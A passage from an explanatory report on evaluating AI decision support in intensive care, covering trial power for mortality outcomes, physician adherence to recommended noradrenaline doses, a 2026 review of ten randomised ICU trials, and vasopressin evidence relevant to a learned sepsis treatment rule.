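| A fifth of the effect | 25% | 24.4% | 81,000 |
| A third of the benefit reaches the control group | 24% | 22% | 6,900 |

Physicians in the Imperial simulation moved roughly a fifth of the way towards the recommended noradrenaline dose, so a fifth is a plausible estimate for practice. If the benefit were proportional to the change in dose, a machine that could lower mortality by three percentage points when followed fully would lower it by only 0.6 points when physicians moved that far. Acceptance on a ward could be higher or lower, so investigators need a bedside study such as XP2 before they can choose a sensible sample size for a trial.

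These numbers are large for intensive care. CLASSIC enrolled 1,554 patients, and a trial of that size would have only about a 29% chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 25% to 22%. *Point-of-Care AI Assistance and Critical Care Outcomes*, a randomised trial that had not started recruiting in May 2026, has a target of 1,000 participants. A trial with 500 patients in each group would have 80% power only if mortality fell from 25% under usual care to about 18%. Small trials can still measure changes in treatment or expose technical faults, but a finding of "no significant difference" in deaths would not rule out a worthwhile benefit or serious harm.

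### What the trials have found

Munoz, Fernandez-Araujo and Ruiz-Cacho (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and computerized decision support in adult intensive care*, reviewed randomised trials published up to November 2025. They found ten trials with about 100,000 patients in total, five testing AI and five testing other computerised decision support.

Eight of the ten improved at least one process measure, such as how early staff recognised deterioration or how closely they followed a protocol. This is fairly easy to achieve by chance, since a trial that tests five independent measures at the 5% level has a 23% chance of finding at least one difference that isn't real. But eight out of ten is far more than chance would produce, so these systems probably change some aspects of care.

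Two trials, one of a sepsis prediction model and one of a machine-learning early-warning system, reported fewer deaths. Most of the others found no consistent effect on patients' outcomes. A warning can help by bringing a physician to the bedside sooner, but the physician still chooses the treatment. The results are therefore somewhat encouraging for AI in intensive care, but they provide little evidence about whether an algorithm can choose a better dose.

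Munoz and colleagues also found that many trial reports did not fully describe the training data, the version of the algorithm or how staff interacted with it. Without knowing the version, a hospital can't tell whether it is buying the system that investigators tested. The Evidence Ladder paper recommends that hospitals continue monitoring after adoption, and review the system again or return to the previous one if patients, practice or the data change substantially.

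No randomised trial of a learned fluid or vasopressor policy for sepsis seems to have reported results, although a small or unpublished one may exist. The closest trial evidence concerns vasopressin. According to Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Septischer Schock* (2026), a randomised trial published in JAMA in November found that starting the drug earlier in septic shock did not reduce deaths or improve other outcomes. This makes a large benefit from Kalimouttou and colleagues' learned rule less likely, because the rule would have started vasopressin at lower noradrenaline doses than physicians did.

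The trial compared earlier with later treatment, whereas the learned rule sets a time for each patient, so the trial does not rule out a benefit from the rule. To test the rule, investigators would have to randomise patients to care with or without its hourly advice. Because the rule would have recommended vasopressin far more widely than physicians used it, such a trial could compare two clearly different treatments if physicians were willing to follow the advice.
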